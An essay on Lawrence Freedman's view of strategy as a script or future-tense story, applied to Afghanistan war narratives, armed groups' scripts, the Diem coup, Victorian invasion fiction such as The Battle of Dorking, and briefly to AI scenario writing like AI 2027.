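# Strategy as Narrative: Lawrence Freedman's Account and Scenario Stories about AI

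## Freedman's account: strategy as a script, not a plan

Sir Lawrence Freedman is a British historian of war who taught at King's College London. In *Strategy: A History* (Oxford University Press, 2013), he argues that strategy is more like a script, or a story told in the future tense, than a plan. Strategists imagine how a situation might unfold, act on the first part, and revise the rest as other people respond. Freedman has also written about strategic narratives, the stories governments and movements use to try to get others to act.

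Stories about the future play a large part in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024, researchers, campaigners and investors have published long scenarios about AI, some with dates, characters and a plot. A scenario describes one possible future step by step, which may not be the one its author thinks most likely. Most of these writers hope their readers will act. Freedman developed his ideas for generals, revolutionaries and managers, but they can also help identify what action these writers want and who is supposed to take it.

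### The author and the book

Freedman became official historian of the Falklands campaign in 1997 and joined the official inquiry into Britain and the Iraq War in 2009, according to the Lowy Institute's short biography, *Lawrence Freedman*. His later books include *The Future of War* (2017), a history of how people have predicted wars, and *Command* (2022). Freedman recalls in *On Strategists and Strategies* (2026) that his interest in strategy began in his schooldays, when he wanted to know how to win over people who were indifferent or hostile. As a student at Manchester from 1967, he read widely about rebels and revolutionaries, admired many of them, and noticed that nearly all had failed.

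*Strategy: A History* runs to more than 700 pages. Its five parts, as described in a review in *Reviews in History*, start with the origins of strategy among chimpanzees, in the Bible and in ancient Greece, then cover military, political and business strategy, and end with theories. Freedman's argument about scripts and stories is in the last part, which takes up fewer than sixty pages and also covers economists' theories of rational choice. The argument is short and suggestive, and Freedman does not develop it into a method.

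### Creating power

Freedman defines strategy as "the art of creating power". In a Prospect interview, *The art of creating power* (2013), he explained that good strategy brings a better result than anyone would expect from the resources available at the start. A party strong enough to get its way without effort hardly needs strategy. Freedman therefore finds the weaker side more interesting, and devotes much of the book to revolutionaries, who face an enormous gap between what they want and what they have.

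In *The Lion versus the Fox*, a review of the book, Hurst points out that this definition lets people assess an outcome but gives them little guidance in achieving a better one. Even assessing the outcome is hard, because to know how much power a strategy created, one has to know what would have happened without it, and there is seldom a comparable historical case that shows this.

Many writers on strategy look for the extra power in cleverness. Freedman distrusts this, and he used David and Goliath to explain why in an October talk, the Carnegie Council's *Strategy* (2013). David's trick depended on a single shot. If the stone had bounced off Goliath's armour, David would have been defenceless. The trick also depended on the Philistines accepting the result, and the next giant would come better prepared. Another review, Stout's *Strategy from Achilles to the RAND Corporation* (2013), calls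 Freedman's distrust of cleverness "shaky ground", because every situation holds some unexpected approach for whoever can find it.

Freedman regards forming coalitions as one of the most important features of successful strategy, and finds it strangely absent from the classic texts. Chimpanzees rarely challenge a dominant male alone; the challenger finds a partner first. Winston Churchill could not plan for victory in 1940, so he aimed at survival and worked to bring the Americans into the war.

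*Position Plays* (Wood, 2019), a master's paper on strategy and communication, opens with a passage from the end of Freedman's book that describes strategy as "always about persuasion". Strategists build coalitions by persuading allies to work with them, and they persuade adversaries that refusing will have consequences. Someone must also put the strategy into words before others can follow it. Language is therefore part of Freedman's theory well before he turns to stories.

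### Why plans fail

Freedman uses "strategic plan" to mean a series of steps, fixed in advance, that leads from available means to a desired end. An engineer can often work this way, since steel and concrete have no intentions. Strategists, as Freedman told Prospect, deal with "other wilful human beings". Enemies resist, and even colleagues and subordinates can be extremely frustrating. Freedman reminded the Carnegie Council of the Prussian field marshal Moltke's observation that no plan survives contact with the enemy. He prefers the boxer Mike Tyson's version, that everybody has a plan until they get punched in the face. Because each step in a plan builds on the one before, an early surprise can ruin all the later steps.

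Freedman's military examples concern the hope of a knockout blow. Napoleon fought the Russians at Borodino in 1812 on the principle that victory in battle brings political victory, but was then stranded in a hostile country, unsure what to do next. Germany's Schlieffen Plan of 1914 was meant to defeat France quickly but led to a long war of attrition. Freedman has returned to this theme repeatedly, most recently in *The Age of Forever Wars* (2025), an essay on why military strategy no longer delivers victory.

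For Freedman, strategy starts "from an existing situation rather than a distant goal", a phrase quoted in Reviews in History. This reverses the usual advice to fix the objective and work backwards. The strategist asks what the problem is, how to diagnose it and how to get round it, with some thought for the stage after next. By the time that stage arrives, the possibilities will have changed, and ambitions may have to grow or shrink to match. Hurst quotes Freedman's conclusion that a strategist can foresee only one action "with any degree of certainty", the central player's own first move. A first move here means the next action a strategy requires from the person or group it serves.

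Nawaf Salam, then Lebanon's ambassador to the United Nations, objected after the Carnegie Council talk that idealists and revolutionaries do not behave like this. He said they pursue goals and count on resources they expect to mobilise along the way. Freedman conceded that ideals matter a great deal, because they inform each move and nobody can inspire people on purely cynical grounds. But he denied that change comes from steady work towards a distant goal. He said radical groups talk about strategy all the time, yet when their moment comes, as it did in Russia in 1917, they act quite differently and under slogans they would once have thought wrong.

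That reply does not fully answer Salam's point. A distant goal may be what attracts the followers. If so, announcing it serves a practical purpose now, and a strategist who starts from the problem at hand may still have good reason to begin with a vision.

### Fast thinking, slow thinking and scripts

Freedman's closing argument draws on psychology, starting with the distinction, associated with Daniel Kahneman, between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow, conscious and analytical. Freedman holds that strategy begins in intuition and passion, although most people would class it as System 2. In his view, strategists deliberate afterwards, looking for arguments for and against what they already feel inclined to do. Stout quotes a more combative wording, in which strategy is "a System 2 process engaged in a tussle with System 1 thinking".

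In Freedman's account, intuition can cause errors, but it also lets experienced people read a situation and see possibilities that others miss. He said in New York that great strategists seldom need to think very long about the right course of action, but they do need to think about how to explain it and get others on their side.

Such quick readings depend on stored expectations, and Freedman borrows the idea of a script to describe them. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson developed the idea at Yale in the mid-1970s while designing computer programs to understand ordinary English. In *Knowledge and Memory*, Schank and Abelson (1995) define a script as what people expect to "happen next in a well-understood situation". In their standard example, a restaurant customer does not have to work out how to convince a stranger to provide food. The customer orders, the waitress brings the order, and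 each can predict what the other will do because both know the two roles. A program with the restaurant script can use the same expectations to fill gaps in a story. If a man in the story orders soup, the program can infer that he eats it.

Scripts are risky because they save thought. Schank and Abelson call script-based understanding "a double-edged sword" because people who know many scripts feel at home in many situations but fail to wonder about things that ought to puzzle them. People do revise their scripts with experience. Someone who expects a fork on every restaurant table learns to make an exception for Japanese restaurants.

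When no script fits, people reach for a particular story they already know. Schank and Abelson asked graduate students to explain why Swale, a champion racehorse, had been found dead at the age of three. The students adapted familiar stories, suggesting murder plots, overdoses and stress. One explanation, based on the singer Janis Joplin, was that too much success too young had ruined Swale. Strategists who face something without precedent are in much the same position, and may be just as satisfied with the explanations they produce.

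Schank and Abelson admitted that their essay was "probably prone to overstatement" and that no definitive body of evidence yet supported either their view or its rivals. Freedman's account doesn't depend on their boldest claim, that virtually all human knowledge rests on stories. It requires only that people have expectations of how situations go and act on them.

### A story in the future tense

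A restaurant script works because the situation is familiar and everyone has learned compatible parts. In a conflict, the situation is at least partly new, and the other side may be following a different script. Strategists therefore have to make their stored expectations explicit, ask whether these still apply, and deliberately compose a sequence of events. Freedman thus moves from the script as a habit of mind to the script as a piece of writing, which System 2 drafts using material from System 1.

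Stout quotes the resulting formula, that strategy is "a story about power told in the future tense". The story has a leading character, which is the person, company, state or movement from whose point of view it is told. Everyone else appears as that character sees them, so their behaviour is what the author is most likely to get wrong. Freedman's short list of strategic virtues therefore includes empathy, by which he means understanding how other people, including opponents, think. The choice of leading character also determines what counts as success. A government and a village in the path of its army may hope for different endings to the same campaign.

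Hurst explains that Freedman prefers the word "script" to "narrative" for describing strategy. "Script" is narrower, so its meaning is easier to control, and it has a natural link with performance. Actors can improvise around a script when another player misses a cue.

Strategy differs from a play because the end of one storyline sets up the next. A playwright can bring everything to a comfortable conclusion, but the winner of an election has to run the country, and the winner of a battle may have to fight another. "It's a soap opera. It's not a three-act drama," Freedman told the Carnegie Council.

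Captain B. A. Friedman, a Marine officer with a similar name, took the opposite view two months later. In The Strategy Bridge's *Strategy as Narrative* (2013), Friedman matches the phases of American military operations to the critic Gustav Freytag's five parts of a play, using the Pacific War as his example. The exposition includes the naval conference of 1921–22, where the United States tried to limit Japan's fleet. The fight for control of the sea is the rising action. The climax comes after the battle of Okinawa, the atomic bombs are part of the falling action, and the occupation of Japan is the denouement. In Friedman's view, strategy needs a long story arc and cannot work like a police series in which each episode stands alone.

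The five acts fit the Pacific War neatly because everyone knows how it ended. Friedman places the climax at Okinawa, but many people place it at Midway, three years earlier, and nobody at Midway could have known which was right. Friedman partly concedes this difficulty by allowing that chance can reverse the situation at any moment and that each side is trying to disrupt the other's plot. Even the denouement began a new story, the long alliance between Japan and the United States. For people in the middle of events, the soap opera is the better guide. But a leader will find it harder to rally followers around a story with no ending, a drawback Freedman does not dwell on.

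### Strategic narratives

So far the story has mainly served the strategist, but Freedman had earlier considered its audience, in a 2006 study of how war was changing. *Goh Keng Swee Command and Staff College Seminar 2013* (2013), a report from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, repeats his definition of a narrative as "a compelling story line that can explain events convincingly" and from which people can draw inferences. The inferences matter most, because a listener who accepts the story should be able to work out what to do next without further instruction.

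In a 2015 chapter on the possibilities and limits of such stories, Freedman added that a strategic narrative is meant "to convince others to act" in ways that keep the story on its desired course, not to predict what will happen. One example is George Kennan's 1947 article on the Soviet Union, which he signed "X". Kennan held that if the United States patiently contained Soviet power, that power would eventually break up or mellow. This was a kind of forecast, but it could come true only if Americans did their part, and it gave them a role for some four decades. In 2011 two serving American officers, Wayne Porter and Mark Mykleby, tried to do the same with a *National Strategic Narrative* under the name "Mr Y".

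Accuracy is therefore the wrong test for a strategic narrative, or at least an incomplete one. A prediction may serve its purpose even if it turns out false, or it may be a self-fulfilling prophecy, which comes true because people believed it and acted accordingly. Someone who writes a warning describes a future in detail, hoping it will never happen, so the course they want lies outside the story, in what frightened readers do next. Freedman's formula covers warnings only if the readers' response counts as part of the plot.

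Freedman told the Carnegie Council that public strategy documents are "always pretty useless". Governments fill them with lists of desirable things, avoid naming opponents for fear of a diplomatic crisis, and keep their real intentions to themselves. A published story can be less dull than a list, but its author has the same reasons to be discreet.

### What stories leave out

Freedman recommends thinking in stories but also distrusts them. He said in the same talk that most people tell stories with themselves at the centre and play down the impersonal factors behind an outcome. In a line Hurst quotes from the book, he similarly complains that business strategy "could suffer from its own heroic myths". Managers credit success to a bold decision and forget chance and circumstance. Stout notes that Freedman also uses Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, an extreme case in which events result from the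 choices of innumerable minor figures while Napoleon imagines that he is in control.

These faults are hard to avoid because they come with the narrative form. A story needs characters, and readers can follow a general or a chief executive more easily than a rise in the price of grain. If a future depends mainly on slow, dispersed causes, a strategic story about it will tend to mislead even when every sentence in it is plausible.

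Storytellers also have little control over how audiences interpret their stories. Freedman mocked writers who treat a narrative as a precision bomb that can be placed inside people's minds to turn Republicans into Democrats. In the 2015 chapter, he argued that a strategic narrative must resonate with what its audience already understands about its own history and culture, so the audience partly determines its content. Freedman described Barack Obama as a gifted orator who still struggled to move the public over the heads of Congress. Actions can also undermine a story. The RSIS report found that military operations faltered wherever words and actions seriously diverged, a problem governments faced in Afghanistan. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, *Sir Lawrence Freedman on the Evolution of Strategy*, Freedman made the related point that digital media make it easier to put a story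 out, but also easier for it to get lost and quicker for others to expose its teller.

### Is a script only a loose plan?

Freedman's contrast between a script and a plan depends partly on how he defines the terms. He treats a plan as a rigid sequence of steps, but a sceptic might object that this describes only the worst planning. Competent planners expect change, prepare alternatives and revise as they go, so on this view a script with room for improvisation is a plan by another name.

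Freedman still values planning. When BCG asked him what use a plan is if it will not survive contact with reality, he cited Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is essential. People who have thought through the possibilities cope better and notice sooner when events depart from what they expected. At the Carnegie Council, Rita Hauser asked whether the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which seemed to her to have had no strategy at all, was an example of the improvisation he favoured. Freedman answered that the Americans did have a strategy for the aftermath, but an extraordinarily optimistic one. They expected that Iraqis would welcome the change, that a functioning administration and a largely intact army would be there to take over, and that the troops could soon leave. Those who saw how this might go wrong were ignored. By the time the Americans began to improvise, they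 were already behind, and they never caught up.

Management scholars had already developed some of these ideas. Wood describes Henry Mintzberg's 1987 proposal that a strategy can be deliberate, when people decide on it and then enact it, or emergent, when it takes shape in response to the situation. Freedman's script is deliberate at the start and emergent after that. It is therefore open to the business scholar Roger Martin's 2014 complaint that "emergent strategy" had become a handy excuse for avoiding difficult choices. Someone who only ever decides the next step can drift for years. Freedman would presumably answer that strategy is about making choices, which a government fails to do when it calls everything important.

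Part of the distinction between a plan and a script still holds. A plan can cover just one party's actions, but a script includes everyone's, so its author must commit to a view of what rivals and allies will do and why, and will learn fairly early whether that view was wrong. A planner who does the same, and who treats the later steps as provisional, as Freedman advises, is writing a script even if it is called a plan. The contrast is useful in practice because it gives readers reason to doubt the later steps of any strategy, and to doubt anyone who describes them as confidently as the first.

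### Freedman and AI

The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) "a fuzzy term for human-level machine intelligence". Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Bess's *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020) distinguishes a fast "hard takeoff", in which machines repeatedly improve themselves, from a slow, incremental "soft" one. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. A race narrative is the story that rival states or companies are competing to reach advanced AI first and that the winner gains lasting power. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario of that name, summarises one such story, in which the United States and China each nationalise their AI efforts to get there first.

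Freedman has written about AI mainly as a military matter. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (2023), he observed that the debate had tended towards "the more apocalyptical scenarios" and disclaimed any specialist knowledge of the technology. He discussed a news report that a drone had turned on its operator in a simulation, which caused a minor storm before it emerged that the supposed simulation was only a thought experiment. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2026), he reviewed a sociological book of the same title, which argues that AI is a tool for human decision-makers and does not replace them. He appears to have published nothing on *AI 2027* or similar scenarios, so any reading of them in his terms extends his argument in a way he has not done himself.

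Freedman's comparison of strategy to a soap opera assumes that the characters survive into the next episode, and this assumption fits scenario stories about AI poorly. He accepts that nuclear weapons changed how people think about war, because a war between major powers would very likely be a catastrophe, but the strategists in his account nearly always have another stage to prepare for. Some writers on AI describe an ending after which most or all people can no longer affect what happens. Advice to concentrate on the next step or two will sound too relaxed to anyone who finds such an ending plausible. But Freedman's history also gives a reason to be cautious about predicting one, since it is full of people who were sure, wrongly, that the decisive moment had come.

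## Strategic narratives and scripts in war: Afghanistan and armed groups

The long war in Afghanistan let scholars test Freedman's idea of a strategic narrative, a story meant to make others act. The United States invaded in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and drove the Taliban from power within months. About fifty countries took part in the war, many of them through the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), which tried to build a new Afghan state. The Taliban fought back and retook the country in August 2021. Most people in the contributing countries saw this as a war of choice, so their governments had to keep explaining why soldiers were there.

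### Selling the war at home

De Graaf, Dimitriu and Ringsmose (2015), in *Strategic Narratives, Public Opinion and War*, compared how thirteen of these countries won, kept or lost public support. They treat a strategic narrative as an answer to three questions: why the country is fighting, what it wants to achieve and how it will achieve it. Voters who accept the answers can fit each piece of news into the story. They may see a soldier's death as part of a worthwhile mission, while voters who don't know what the mission is will see only a loss.

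Governments answered these questions very differently. Danish leaders said their soldiers were fighting both for Denmark's security and for the Afghans, and persuaded the public to back an unusually costly operation. Italian leaders spoke of a "peace mission". German leaders had not foreseen a combat mission and ended up talking about "war-like circumstances". Dutch politicians argued over whether their troops were in Uruzgan province to fight or to rebuild.

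The editors concluded that the content and coherence of these narratives did much to shape public attitudes. Shifting aims were a problem because each new aim changed the reason given for the war and made people wonder what had happened to the old one. Events in Afghanistan limited what any government could say, as did domestic politics, since a coalition cabinet, unlike a president, has to agree on its story. The editors also noticed that the governments most reluctant to send troops to dangerous areas were those that attached the least importance to the war. Some narratives may therefore have been weak because the governments telling them did not care very much about the war.

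The Dutch case shows that a strategic narrative can fail with its most important audience, which here was a coalition partner rather than the public. In *Fighting the War at Home*, Dimitriu and de Graaf (2016) tested the hypothesis that strategic narratives can shape and sustain public support. They extended an earlier model by adding counternarratives, the stories told by a mission's opponents. In February 2010 Wouter Bos, the Labour leader and deputy prime minister, resigned from the government, which by their account effectively ended both the coalition and the mission.

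Comparisons like these cannot fully separate cause from effect. A consistent story may win support, but a government with a popular war also finds it easier to keep its story consistent.

### Did the story fail, or the strategy?

Betz (2015) argues in *Strategic Narrative and Strategic Incoherence* that an incoherent strategic narrative was a main cause of the indecision in the Iraq and Afghanistan campaigns. Governments struggled to find arguments that would give the campaigns force, and in Betz's view the lack of a compelling story led to defeat and divided NATO. The chapter's title suggests that the strategy was incoherent too. If so, better speechwriting could not have rescued the war, because governments had no settled strategy to describe.

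A former US government spokesperson gave a similar account in Just Security shortly before the withdrawal. The United States could point to measurable progress in health care, education and justice, but it never seemed able to define success, or even what would be "good enough". Without a consistent long-term strategy, its officials had trouble putting together an overall narrative.

Britain, which lost 453 troops and by one estimate spent around £20 billion, is a well-documented example. Cawkwell (2014), in *UK Strategy in Afghanistan, 2001-2014*, identifies three competing official narratives, about stabilising the country, fighting the drug trade and fighting terrorism. Different parts of the British state promoted them for their own institutional reasons, and they could conflict. For example, destroying opium crops might turn farmers against the government that British troops were trying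 to strengthen. The aim behind all three narratives, which Cawkwell calls "unstatable", was to meet the expectations of the United States and NATO. Ministers could hardly tell bereaved families that this was the main reason for the war. Cawkwell argues that officials turned to "strategic communication", an organised effort to promote a single message, partly to get round this difficulty.

British leaders also changed their message, at first talking a good deal about liberal values and later emphasising national security. By 2014, politicians across the coalition were claiming success because al-Qaeda had largely left Afghanistan, the Taliban were out of power and the Afghan army and police had improved. Cawkwell points out that the coalition had achieved the first two within months of the invasion. Most of the effort after that went into stabilisation, which the new story mostly left out.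 Cawkwell also thought the Taliban were unlikely ever to recover their former power, but they did so less than seven years later.

This evidence supports Betz's claim that the story was confused, but it gives much less support to his claim that the confusion contributed to the defeat. Denmark's narrative worked at home, and the Taliban still won. Although a coherent story can keep troops in the field longer, it can't make Afghans support an unpopular government.

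In their chapter of the 2015 volume, Alister Miskimmon, Ben O'Loughlin and Laura Roselle distinguish policy narratives, about a particular war or issue, from identity narratives, about what kind of country is acting, and system narratives, about how the world is ordered. They accept that Betz and Freedman know about these wider stories, but object that both analyze war narratives in isolation from them. Leaders use narratives to influence others, but are also constrained by them. A great power that describes itself as the leader of the free world, for example, has already limited what it can say about losing a small war.

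Britain's case fits this objection well, since its trouble came as much from its view of itself as a loyal ally as from anything in Helmand, the province where most of its troops fought. But a theory with three levels of narrative is harder to prove wrong, because after any failure a scholar can probably find some mismatch between the levels and blame that.

### Why the war lasted, and why it ended

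In *Narratives and War*, published in *International Security*, Walldorf (2022) argues that strategic narratives explain both how long the American war in Afghanistan lasted and why it ended. The theory is based on "audience costs for inaction", the political damage a leader suffers at home for failing to act. After 2001, Americans widely shared a story about the need to fight terrorism abroad. Walldorf argues that this story pushed Barack Obama in 2009 and Donald Trump in 2017 to send more troops. As the story weakened, doing less became less politically damaging, and Joe Biden ended the war in 2021.

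Walldorf, who teaches at Wake Forest University, said in an August 2021 interview with the university that the terrorism narrative set a standard of toughness that presidents felt they had to meet to win elections. Frequent shows of strength by al-Qaeda and the Islamic State (ISIS) sustained the narrative. Obama and Trump both wanted to rethink Afghan policy but found little room to do so, partly because many in Congress were willing to use public fear to press for a bigger commitment. The defeat of the ISIS caliphate and successes against al-Qaeda later gave Biden the room that Obama and Trump had lacked.

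The simplest rival explanation is that countries fight until a war's losses and expense outweigh what it is worth to them. Tuck (2012), in *Afghanistan*, takes this principle from the Prussian theorist Clausewitz and asks why this war was so hard to end if ending a war should be so straightforward. The figures do not fit a simple calculation. According to Malkasian, a historian of the war, more than 1,500 American military personnel died and over 15,000 were wounded between 2009 and 2012, the years of Obama's troop surge. That was more casualties than in all the other years of the war's first 18 or so. At the surge's height the war was costing about $110 billion a year. The United States left almost a decade later, when the war was costing it far less. A defender of this explanation could reply that the lower costs made staying bearable.

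Walldorf's theory has a similar difficulty with the surge. According to Malkasian, Obama planned to begin withdrawing the extra troops in mid-2011, well before the defeat of the caliphate. If Walldorf holds that a strong narrative pushes presidents to escalate, he also has to explain why the same president could bring so many troops home.

Another rival explanation is misjudgement. At a United States Institute of Peace (USIP) discussion, officials and academics said that Washington was slow to seek negotiations because officials thought they could win and considered talking to the Taliban too politically risky. Agencies worked in isolation, and a desire for vengeance clouded their judgement. By the time officials changed their minds, the United States had too little leverage to get much beyond the withdrawal of its own troops. Part of this supports Walldorf, because the political risk of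 talks is an audience cost. Overconfidence is a separate cause that would have prolonged the war even without pressure from voters.

Politicians may also trap themselves. *The war on terror and the victory trap* notes that in September 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, thought eliminating terrorism from the earth was too high a threshold. In a strategy the next year, the government accepted some terrorist risk as permanent. Yet between October 2005 and July 2006, as the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq went badly, George W. Bush said seven times that the country would never accept "anything less than complete victory". Obama and Trump followed the same pattern. Such talk adds to the audience costs that later make it hard for leaders to leave a war.

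*Knowledge, power and the failure of US peacemaking in Afghanistan 2018–21* (Theros, 2023) also explains the end of the war through narrative, but attributes it to the rise of a new one. Theros argues that isolationists on the right and anti-imperialists on the left united around the call to "end forever wars", and that withdrawal came to be seen as peace. In February 2020 the Trump administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha that excluded the Afghan government. In Theros's account, American officials had recast their Afghan allies as spoilers and the Taliban as peacemakers. The article draws on documents, interviews and personal involvement in the peace process, which gave Theros unusual access and perhaps a stake in the argument.

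Both accounts could be right, since an old story may lose influence while a new one spreads. But they place the turning point under different presidents. If the Doha agreement was decisive, Biden inherited a withdrawal already under way, and his choice in 2021 looks less free.

A deeper problem for Walldorf's theory is that the narrative and the threat rose and fell together. If attacks strengthen the narrative and a lack of attacks weakens it, presidents may have been responding to the attacks rather than to the narrative. The theory is most convincing where a president wanted to leave but felt unable to, because the pressure then came from the audience. Three decisions by three presidents are suggestive, but they are too few to show that narratives explain the length of wars in general.

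### Scripts that mislead their own users

Governments aimed these stories at voters and allies, but people who use force also tell stories to themselves. In *Scripts of Terror*, Wilkinson (2020) asks why armed groups keep choosing terrorism when it rarely achieves their political aims. Wilkinson applies the idea of a script, a stored expectation of how a situation will unfold, to Islamist groups in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. Freedman supervised Wilkinson's doctoral thesis at King's College London.

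Wilkinson treats the groups' leaders as rational people who take mental short cuts, and identifies eight scripts, including survival, mobilisation, provocation and attrition. In a provocation script, a group attacks to make the government overreact, and expects the brutality to drive the population to the group's side. Each step sounds plausible, but the plan fails if the government represses the group effectively or if the population blames the attackers.

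The Egyptian material covers the longest period, from the Muslim Brotherhood in the late 1940s to Egyptian Islamic Jihad and the Islamic Group in the early 2000s. Wilkinson gives three reasons why the Egyptian scripts failed, according to a review in E-International Relations. The groups overestimated what they could do with their means. They oversimplified cause and effect, so they did not foresee how reprisals would disrupt the sequence of events they expected. They also borrowed scripts from other places that did not fit their circumstances. The Saudi and Yemeni cases, which involve al-Qaeda, Ansar al-Sharia and ISIS, show a similar gap between what the groups expected and what happened.

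The evidence comes from the groups' own publications and from interviews with diplomats, security officials and former members. The reviewer praises this research but finds the theory less clear. Wilkinson does not fully explain where the scripts come from, and it can be hard to tell a script from a strategy. A group might choose violence because it believes in a script, or choose violence first and then look for a script to justify it. The reviewer also thinks the book neglects ideology, emotion and identity. Nearly all of Wilkinson's groups fell short of their aims, so the study cannot show whether successful groups had better scripts or just weaker enemies.

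States can make the same kind of mistake. In *The Art of Creating Power*, a 2017 collection of essays on Freedman's work, Jeffrey Michaels's chapter "Essence of Indecision" examines "coup scripts" and the Kennedy administration's dealings with Ngo Dinh Diem, the president of South Vietnam. A coup script is an expectation about who will move against a ruler, how outsiders should behave and what sort of government will follow.

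By the summer of 1963 some American officials had decided that Diem's high-handed rule was hurting the war against the communist insurgency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1963 State Department Cable Authorizing the Overthrow of Ngo Dinh Diem* recounts that in August, while many senior members of the administration were away, a small group of these officials persuaded Kennedy to approve a plan to push Diem out. South Vietnamese generals overthrew Diem on 1 November and killed him the next day. The officials had hoped for a government that would fight the war better, but great instability followed, which the Hoover Institution links to the landing of the first US Marines at Danang in March 1965.

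Historians disagree about how far this was an accident. The Cipher Brief's *The Original Sin of Vietnam*, a review of Jack Cheevers's book on the coup, stresses bureaucratic infighting, poor judgement and the cable. But the National Security Archive (2013) traces American support for the coup to Kennedy and rejects the story of a "cabal" of officials. Hughes, in *Silence*, reports that Kennedy secretly taped 23 White House meetings on the case for and against regime change.

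The twenty-three meetings suggest that long deliberation did not correct the officials' expectations about what would follow Diem. If a few officials had slipped the cable past a distracted president, the affair would mostly be a lesson about office procedure. The meetings are also hard to reconcile with the idea of a script as a short cut, because people who confidently expect a certain outcome do not usually need to discuss it so often. The officials may have had a script for removing Diem but very little idea of what to do afterwards.

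### Two tests for later stories

One question these wars raise about any strategic story, including a scenario about AI, is whether it matches events. A story can fail this test only if it makes claims that could turn out wrong. American officials never defined success in Afghanistan, which made their story hard to test. A scenario with dates and named steps is much easier to check. It also helps to know what the storytellers believed in private. According to The Nation's review, *A 20-Year Debacle in Afghanistan*, Craig Whitlock's book on the war uses official interviews and leaked cables to argue that three administrations in a row failed to tell the truth. Comparing a story with events works less well for warnings, because the people who give them hope to be wrong.

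The other question is whether the tellers revise the story when events go against it, and whether they admit doing so. Neither the British government nor the Egyptian groups revised their stories in the way Freedman recommends. The British government changed its account of Afghanistan largely by forgetting its earlier aims. The Egyptian groups switched scripts over the decades but kept returning to violence.

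The 2015 comparison found, however, that publics respond to coherent narratives. A government that keeps correcting its story, even honestly, can sound as if it doesn't know what it is doing, so leaders have a reason to repeat a story they no longer believe. Scenario writers face similar pressure once a particular date or ending has made them famous.

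## Future-war fiction: The Battle of Dorking and The Day After

Writers imagined future wars to influence policy long before governments had to explain the war in Afghanistan. Freedman's *The Future of War* covers about 150 years of such predictions. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book quotes him calling any prediction of war "about the present as much as the future", and adds that these predictions usually serve a political purpose. Freedman said in an interview in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Future of War* that many were "designed to influence current decisions". These tell readers that one choice leads to a bright future and another to a terrible fate.

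Novelists have often written about a cunning enemy surprising a feckless Western country that has neglected its defences. The Strategy Bridge traces this plot from "The Battle of Dorking", an 1871 short story about a German invasion of England, to recent thrillers about China. Much evidence survives of how people responded to "The Battle of Dorking" and to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest.

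### An engineer turns to fiction

George Tomkyns Chesney was an officer in the Bengal Engineers who was severely wounded at Delhi in 1857. Kirkwood (2012), in *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain*, reports that Chesney's nonfiction book *Indian Polity* (1868) proposed reforms to British rule in India, many of which the authorities adopted over the next few decades. He came home in 1870 to found an engineering college near London. Prussia and its German allies were defeating France that winter, and Britain was arguing about how to reform its own army.

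In February 1871 Chesney suggested to the publisher John Blackwood that a tale of a successful invasion might be "a useful way of bringing home to the country" the need for a thorough reorganisation. Clarke (1997), who quotes the letter in *Before and After The Battle of Dorking*, explains that the idea was new because British writers on defence had relied on tracts and pamphlets. In 1850 Sir Francis Head had imagined a French army capturing London, but in one part of a 410-page work that only specialists were likely to read. Chesney took his method from the French novelists Erckmann and Chatrian, whose narrator is a conscript in Napoleon's wars.

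*Blackwood's Magazine* printed the story anonymously in May 1871. An old man tells his grandchildren, who are about to emigrate, about events fifty years earlier, when he was a Volunteer, or part-time soldier. Trouble in India, on the American border and near the Bosporus has scattered Britain's ships and troops. An enemy that Chesney never names, but whose soldiers speak German, wins a brief naval battle and lands in Sussex. The defenders make a stand on the hills near Dorking, a market town and railway junction south of London. The narrator and his comrades are poorly equipped, and they march back and forth with little idea of what they are supposed to do. A rumour spreads that the enemy has taken Woolwich, the country's only arsenal. The line breaks, London falls and the war is over. Germany keeps Malta and Gibraltar, the United States gets Canada and the West Indies, and Britain has to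 pay taxes to its conqueror. The old man's bitterest thought is that all this "might have been so easily prevented".

Chesney persuades readers largely through the grandfather's hindsight. Because the grandfather knows how the war ended, every earlier effort to save money and every delay looks like a cause of defeat. Nobody in 1871 could see events that way, and a reader who accepts his view has already accepted most of Chesney's argument.

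In Freedman's terms, the leading character is the British nation and the first move is to reform the army. Chesney's warning is clear, but scholars disagree about what kind of reform he wanted. Clarke says the issue was conscription, and the story's last paragraph does condemn politicians who opposed "the enforced arming of its manhood". Kirkwood cites the historian Howard Bailes, who counts Chesney among the earliest supporters of a small, highly professional army that would not try to match continental armies.

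### Replies from journalists, politicians and officers

Blackwood reprinted the May issue seven times and then sold the story as a sixpenny pamphlet. According to Kirkwood, the pamphlet sold over 80,000 copies in June and another 30,000 in July. Publishers in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand brought out their own editions within months.

The Times complained on 8 May that the story was starting a new panic just when the country was spending money to end old ones. In June the newspaper printed a story in reply, "The Second Armada", which it had hired the journalist Abraham Hayward to write. The accompanying editorial argued that "One imaginary history is, as far as argument goes, as good as another". About twenty other counter-stories appeared, including *What Happened after the Battle of Dorking* and *The Other Side at the Battle of Dorking*, in which an old German reminisces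 to "mein lieber Fritz". By July there was a music-hall song in which the Volunteers drive out the invader.

William Gladstone, the Liberal prime minister, was trying to hold down public spending. He told a working men's club at Whitby that such "follies" made Britain ridiculous abroad and cost taxpayers more and more money. "Be on your guard against alarmism," he said. Kirkwood takes the speech as a sign that the Liberals saw *The Battle of Dorking* as a real threat to their policy. The speech shows that Gladstone thought the story might sway the public, but a change in policy would be stronger evidence of its influence.

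As The Times said, a story cannot prove its own conclusion, but readers could check some of its details, and army officers did so the following year. In January 1872 the Liberal MP William Vernon Harcourt wrote to the paper that an invasion of Britain was "impossible". A correspondent signing as "J.S.L." replied that in 1805 a French admiral had lured Nelson's fleet across the Atlantic and left the Channel open for nearly three weeks. Harcourt answered that he feared a hansom cab more than a German.

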